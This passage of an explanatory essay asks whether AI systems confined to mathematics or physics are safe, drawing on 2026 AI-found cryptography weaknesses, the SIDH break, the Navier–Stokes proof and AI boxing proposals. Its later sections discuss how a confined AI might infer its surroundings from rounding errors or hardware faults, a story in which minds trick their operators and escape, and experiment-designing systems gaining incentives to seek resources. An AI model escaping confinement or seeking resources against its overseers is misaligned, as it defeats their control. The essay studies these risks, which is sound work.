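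An eavesdropper who knows 3233 and 17 lacks only the number 3120, which anyone who can factor 3233 can work out. Dividing 3233 by each prime in turn takes at most 16 divisions, since 53 is the sixteenth prime. For a 600-digit number, this approach could take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and even the best published methods are far too slow.

The private exponent also lets its owner sign data. A software company can sign an update to show that it is genuine, and customers' computers check the signature with the public key. A thief with the private exponent could sign a malicious program and those computers would accept it, which may be worth more to the thief than reading messages.

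Some public-key encryption is secure only if factoring large numbers is slow, and nobody has proved that it must be. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. People trust these systems mainly because many clever people have failed to break them, which is weak evidence that a much better mathematician would also fail.

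Mathematicians have misjudged whether mathematics could do harm before. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. RSA, an encryption method based on number theory, appeared 37 years later.

### The discoveries announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other US government bodies issued a warning after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies connected these discoveries directly to AI's success with unsolved problems in mathematics, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

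Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained where the discoveries came from in a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, that some cryptography in use on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms themselves. Programmers can't remove them by fixing bugs, because even a bug-free program would have them.

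The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. Whitehouse too saw no immediate threat.

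Keeping the algorithms secret has proved difficult. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects guesses by other experts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told people to remove and inferred that the problem may lie in certain widely used elliptic curves, the basis of the main alternative to RSA. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was "broken". Neither has official confirmation. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA with a 617-digit n.

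Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual sense. They may call a system broken if an attack needs noticeably fewer steps than the system's designers promised. Suppose a system is supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and someone finds an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰. The attack is about 260,000 times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to complete it.

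So a weakness can be real without being an emergency. Axios similarly reported, in an article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, added their support in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

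Anthropic and OpenAI said that the new discoveries do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rely on different mathematics. Fortunately, cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, so replacements for the old algorithms were ready when the discoveries were made.

A future attack can also expose messages sent today. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding whether to worry. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

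$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption, and a practical attack is 15 years away. A thief who copies the encrypted records today could read them in 15 years, while they are still sensitive. The new encryption would protect only data sent after the replacement.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives government agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Where an upgrade isn't yet possible, the NSA suggests using larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap.

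The response can also do harm. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the government's announcement, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Some people therefore lost money because of the mathematical discovery, although there are no reports that anyone had used it to read messages.

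### Anthropic's papers on lattices

On November 30, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography. Many people confused these with the secret findings, but the companies say the two are unrelated. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. To make these systems faster, their designers use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns.

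Anthropic had shared its results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives their verdict. The main result is a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The computation it requires grows much more slowly than expected as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases.

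A simplified comparison shows the difference. If the cost of an attack is 2ⁿ, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If the cost is

$$n^{\log_2 n},$$

the same change raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Users who hoped to make their messages much safer by doubling n would then gain far less than they thought.

These illustrative figures leave out constant factors, which are enormous for the real attack. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The comparison above also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because they keep n at 256 and add components to increase security.

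CIRG still expects improvements to the attack soon and can't say whether they will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the switch to the current standards, at the highest security level each application can support, while developing alternatives based on other mathematics. Anthropic's papers also contain results that strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, so they slightly help both attackers and defenders.

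### How much a theorem can change

Even a result that overturns a famous assumption about hard problems may have no practical effect on security. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The usual method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had long assumed that no method could have an exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent was 3.

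Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions, using an algorithm that Claude discovered and they then simplified and strengthened. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement is a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008} \approx 1.011,$$

or about 1% fewer steps, even before counting the extra work that the new method involves. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. A few researchers, including Vassilevska Williams, had proposed encryption based on the hardness of related problems, but banks and browsers don't use it.

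A less famous theorem did far more damage to a cryptographic system. In 1997, Ernst Kani published a result in pure geometry about curves and the surfaces they can form. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a post-quantum encryption scheme based on other properties of curves. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used Kani's theorem to break SIDH. Their program recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

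Earlier that month, NIST had kept a version of SIDH in its competition for new standards. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic, but few systems relied on it, so the break did little harm. The same break ten years later might have affected much of the internet.

In 1997, nobody had reason to think Kani's theorem was dangerous, because the encryption scheme it later helped to break did not exist. This is a serious problem for any plan to let a mathematics-only system publish only harmless results. A reviewer can withhold a fast factoring method, but nobody can check a new theorem against encryption schemes that have not been invented yet.

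AI may also shorten the delay between a theorem and its use. It took 25 years for someone to connect Kani's theorem with an attack, partly because few people knew both subjects well. A model trained on both literatures could look for such connections as soon as a scheme appears. For example, according to CIRG, OpenAI's recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a general assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, has already led to new attacks on structured lattices. The running time of these attacks still grows almost exponentially, so their effect on security is closer to that of the 3SUM result than to that of Kani's theorem.

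### What makes a result dangerous

Kani's theorem was useful to attackers because Castryck and Decru could turn it into a program that finished in an hour. A proof that a fast factoring method exists, with no description of the method, would not let anyone decrypt messages.

But knowing that a method exists can help people find it. Suppose a rival laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain system has a weakness. A thorough search would cost $10 million, and finding the weakness would be worth $50 million. The expected return is $5 million, so the laboratory doesn't look. If an announcement convinces it that the chance is 95%, the expected return rises to $47.5 million, and the search becomes well worth funding. Anthropic and OpenAI may have encouraged such searches by announcing that they had found weaknesses, even though they revealed nothing about how they found them. The single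 bit from Alice's oracle might likewise be enough to start a search.

Results can also help defenders. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, hopes that AI will discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. A proof that a problem is hard would give users better protection than decades of failed attacks. Attacks can also lead to defences. Cryptographers have since used the ideas that broke SIDH to build new signature schemes.

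An attack on encryption may be more dangerous strategically if it is kept secret than if it is published. Publishing it helps criminals for a while, but also gives everyone a reason to replace the weak system. If one government keeps the attack secret, it could read other people's messages for years, because they would see no reason to change their encryption.

The value of a mathematical result also depends on what else its holder has. A burglar with a fast factoring method but no intercepted messages has little to decrypt, while an intelligence agency with years of stored traffic could start reading at once. The NSA has mixed motives because it protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

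### Should the research go on?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes being cautious about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser wants AI companies to coordinate with governments and cryptographers before disclosing a threat to systems in use. But she thinks the research should continue, because cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and because adversaries will not stop when legitimate researchers do. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

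Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval in their joint statement. However, they and Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

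The pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could let others find the same weaknesses first. But a laboratory that finds an attack also creates something for spies to steal, and Axios reported that American intelligence officials feared this. Because a discovery can leak, Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure is less secure than it looks.

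Her case is still good when a replacement is ready. Defenders who find a weakness then have a reason to hurry and know which systems to replace first. Her case is weaker when no replacement exists, or when the old algorithm is built into equipment that nobody can update. A discovery may then help attackers long before defenders can respond.

### Is the system responsible for the harm?

One reply is that people do all of this harm. Before a theorem about factoring can expose anyone's messages, someone has to write a program, obtain encrypted data and decide to misuse it. Most data breaches also don't involve breaking the mathematics behind encryption. Paoletto cites IBM's finding that human error causes most of them.

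This may be right about blame, and it also matters for safety. A system that only prints proofs will not hide an attack from its owners or choose a victim, unless it also has goals and ways to pursue them. Its owners can keep a dangerous result secret, warn the people it threatens and wait for them to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI did much of this in 2026, although their models were general-purpose.

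But a strategically inert system must also be unable to give anyone else significant power. The reply includes the concession that mathematical results can give people such power, and is otherwise only about who is responsible for using it. So it doesn't successfully defend the claim about outputs.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. Most theorems, including most famous ones, give no one noticeable power over events outside mathematics. A prover that works on classifying knots is much less likely to produce a dangerous result than one that works on factoring, so a prover's owners can lower the risk by choosing its problems carefully.

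A prover's owners can't remove the risk by forbidding it to work on cryptography, because problems that look unrelated may be closely connected. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used reductions, which are proofs that a fast solution to one problem yields a fast solution to another, to get faster methods for problems about numbers, networks and branching diagrams from a single algorithm for multiplying matrices. If someone found a reduction from factoring to a harmless-looking problem about graphs, a prover that solved the graph problem quickly would also have broken RSA.

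## Is physics as safe a subject for AI as mathematics?

A theorem about graphs is true in every possible universe, so a system that proves it learns nothing about the universe it is in. Physics describes this universe, including the silicon in the system's processors and the materials in any weapon its owners might build. Hubinger's STEM AI would nevertheless study physics and engineering as well as mathematics.

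How much danger this adds depends on the kind of physics. Physics ranges from theorems about equations, to theories that include measured constants, to the design of materials and devices, to the design of experiments. The further a system goes along this range, the more it must know about the world. The three claims fail at different points along the range.

### A theorem about an ideal fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

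$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\nabla^2 u + f,$$

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up everything that pushes on it. Viscosity is a kind of friction, which smooths out differences in speed. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could still develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

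OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a fluid's motion can break down even when the force acting on it is smooth. The fluid starts at rest, and the force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches thin, speeding up as it shrinks. Its energy stays finite. The energy of a region of radius r moving at speed v is proportional to r³v², so if the radius halves while the speed doubles, the energy falls by half. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown while keeping the outside force smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, building on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

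Nobody can build anything with this vortex, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, while real fluids are made of molecules. Halving a one-centimetre vortex 25 times would shrink it to about the size of a water molecule, and the equations would stop describing water long before then. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives this as the reason the result has no immediate practical consequences.

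Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, asked engineers what the proof would change. "Not much", said Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specialises in turbulence. He would rather have better simulation software. A new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and by his estimate about half of that goes on building and testing physical prototypes, because the software is so poor. The theorem does not help with this, though the methods used to prove it might eventually do so.

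The three claims are about as strong for mathematical physics of this kind as they are for pure mathematics. The proof does not depend on the viscosity of water, because rescaling time and speed turns a proof for one viscosity into a proof for any other. A system could find the proof without knowing that water exists. OpenAI's agents were not a test of a confined system, because they could run code and read a saved copy of the internet.

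### What measured constants add

The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, contains about 26 numbers that physicists have to measure because nobody can derive them. If physicists knew each of them to ten digits, the whole list would contain

$$26\times 10\times\log_2 10\approx 864\text{ bits},$$

or about as much information as a line and a half of text. Together with the theory's equations, these numbers determine in principle how silicon conducts electricity and how explosives burn.

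In practice, working this out is far too slow. An exact description of 300 particles that each have two possible states can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists and engineers therefore use approximations and check them against measurements. A system that knew only the constants would still be far from able to design a bomb.

The claim about goals is weaker for physics, though. Unlike a prover that knows only logic, a system that knows about electrons and silicon has some of the concepts it would need to form the goal of getting more processors, even if it doesn't know that anyone has built a computer.

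AI is already very good at calculations in theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, so that no model could have memorised them. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives Astra's score as 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per problem. Some of Astra's apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the human answers, which may explain why the two scores differ. Language models have also proposed faster ways to calculate what happens when particles collide, according to Wehlen's *AI agents act as search tool for more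 efficient collider physics calculations* (2026).

In Raju's test, people had chosen the questions and already knew the answers. Progress is much slower where nobody can check the result. Huxiu gives the example of quantum gravity. An AI can produce consistent theories of it, but nobody can find out which is true because the necessary experiments are far beyond present technology.

### How much can a system infer from a little data?

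If a system could work out the rest of physics from a few clues, restricting its data would offer little protection. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about this possibility. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars flickering in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, they have received a picture of about 4.2 million bits, and another arrives ten years later. By the fifth picture, they understand the physics of the senders' universe well enough to predict most of what they see. They eventually persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then break into computers and trick someone into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. All of these events take place within three days of the aliens' time.

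Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

He accepts that inference has limits. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits can single out at best one of 2ⁿ equally likely theories. This limit is loose, because a theory that takes 1,000 characters to write down is about 8,000 bits long, and the first picture in the story contains 500 times as many bits.

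A more useful limit for safety is that an AI can't learn anything about a quantity from bits that are uncorrelated with it. The truth of a theorem is uncorrelated with the charge on an electron, so a prover could not discover that charge from any number of theorems. It could still learn some information about the people who chose the theorems from their choices.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied to the apple claim in 2023. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other. Consider two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

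$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1^2}{0.5^2}\approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\text{ newtons}.$$

The gravitational attraction between two apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple more than seven billion times harder. A webcam would show the apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction between them, which looks like evidence against Newton. The footage would fit equally well with the camera being in an accelerating spaceship, or with the ground pulling on everything with a constant force.

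Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 18th century, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind. The early evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory was subtler still, and included an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also admits that the pictures of an apple and some grass that accompany the argument are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

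This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence can replace experiments. It doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only that general relativity would be on the list of candidate theories. A mind fluent in curved geometry might well put it there. But an engineer needs to know which theory on the list is true and the right numbers to use with it.

The objection is less reassuring about STEM AI, because its developers would have to give it the results of centuries of experiments, rather than three frames of video, to get useful engineering out of it.

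### Training on invented laws

In *Side-channels* (2022), Dalrymple, who later designed the Safeguarded AI programme, proposed keeping those results from a system by training it only on data that would be just as likely in another universe. His example is a universe where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds build the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. A program that learns Go by playing against itself meets this condition. Training on simulations of randomly shaped objects that obey Newton's laws would be riskier but more useful to engineers.

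The system might still learn about our universe from the computer it runs on. To prevent this, Dalrymple would remove clocks, network connections and sources of randomness. The training program would then compute a fixed mathematical function, whose result is the same on any machine that computes it correctly.

Readers pointed out that arithmetic results carry traces of the computer that produced them. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A system that saw enough of these rounding errors might work out how the machine divides a long sum among its processors. Others worried about hardware faults. Dalrymple cited a rate of at most 20 memory faults per billion hours of use. Training GPT-3 took up to three million hours of processor time, so the whole run would average at most 0.06 faults, and a random fault carries no information about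 viruses or people. He was "prepared to bet the farm" that a careful laboratory could keep an AI from learning any virology this way, but he did not expect laboratories to be careful by default.

It is harder to say what such a system could do. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) claimed that this sort of confinement need not reduce performance at all. One critic asked how the system would design a faster processor, since that requires detailed knowledge of today's factories, the available tools and the software the processor must run. All of these would be different in the octopuses' universe. The post's author conceded that this might be a big problem but still thought the approach worth testing.

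The critic is right about processors. The Bohr model explains the colours of light hydrogen emits but not how silicon conducts, so a system that knew no other physics could not design a transistor. Simpler engineering looks more feasible. A system that had practised on beams of random strength and weight could design a bridge once someone supplied a few numbers for steel. The more ambitious the device, the more of the real world people would have to describe to the system, and the less protection the invented physics would give.

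### From calculations to devices

The claim about abilities fails once a system designs real devices, because engineering is one of the worldly skills the system is supposed to lack. The claim about outputs also becomes much weaker, since a design for a better missile is harmful even if one for a better battery may not be.

Hubinger's examples of what STEM AI could achieve, protein folding and nanotechnology, are both physical science. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold using about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. Nanotechnology would mean building machines out of individual molecules. Hubinger writes that such work could lead to a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that its holder could overpower everyone else. A system that gives its owners such a lead cannot be strategically inert. Hubinger does not claim that it would be, and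 his proposal is partly meant to provide that power.

In the 2021 chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky hoped that people might survive by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he called "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous" than the alternatives. He thought it would be worse to have one write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. He seems to rank mathematics as less dangerous than all of these, since he told Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

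Yudkowsky illustrated the level of power he had in mind by imagining machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He said he did not plan to do this, partly because machines that operate in the open world would be especially hard to align. His ranking also concerns superintelligence. A weaker system might write useful AI code long before it could design such machines, so with today's systems, nanotechnology may be the more distant danger.

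### Designing experiments

A system that designs experiments affects the world even before anyone uses its discoveries, because people or robots carry out its instructions and send back the results. If its reward depends on finding out which of two theories is true, it will also do better with a larger detector or more laboratory time, and it can request both. This gives it an incentive to seek resources, which a prover with a fixed budget lacked, so the claim about goals loses most of its remaining support.

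However, the need for experiments also gives people a means of control. If titotal is right that no amount of intelligence can replace the right equipment, whoever runs the laboratory can limit what the system learns. They can refuse a request for a dangerous virus, for example, or insist on knowing what it is for. This works only while people understand the experiments well enough to recognise the dangerous ones.

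### What states already restrict

Governments have treated some physics as dangerous since the 1940s. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies no matter who worked the information out, so it could cover a design that an AI derived from public textbooks.

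Secrecy has had limited success. In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case several months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience or access to secrets to design a nuclear bomb. They produced a credible design in less than three years.

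Someone with a design for a nuclear bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build it, and these are much harder to get than a physics textbook. International inspectors therefore keep track of both materials. Mathematics has no equivalent safeguard. A thief with a fast factoring method needs only a computer and some encrypted messages, so a dangerous theorem can be easier to use than a bomb design.
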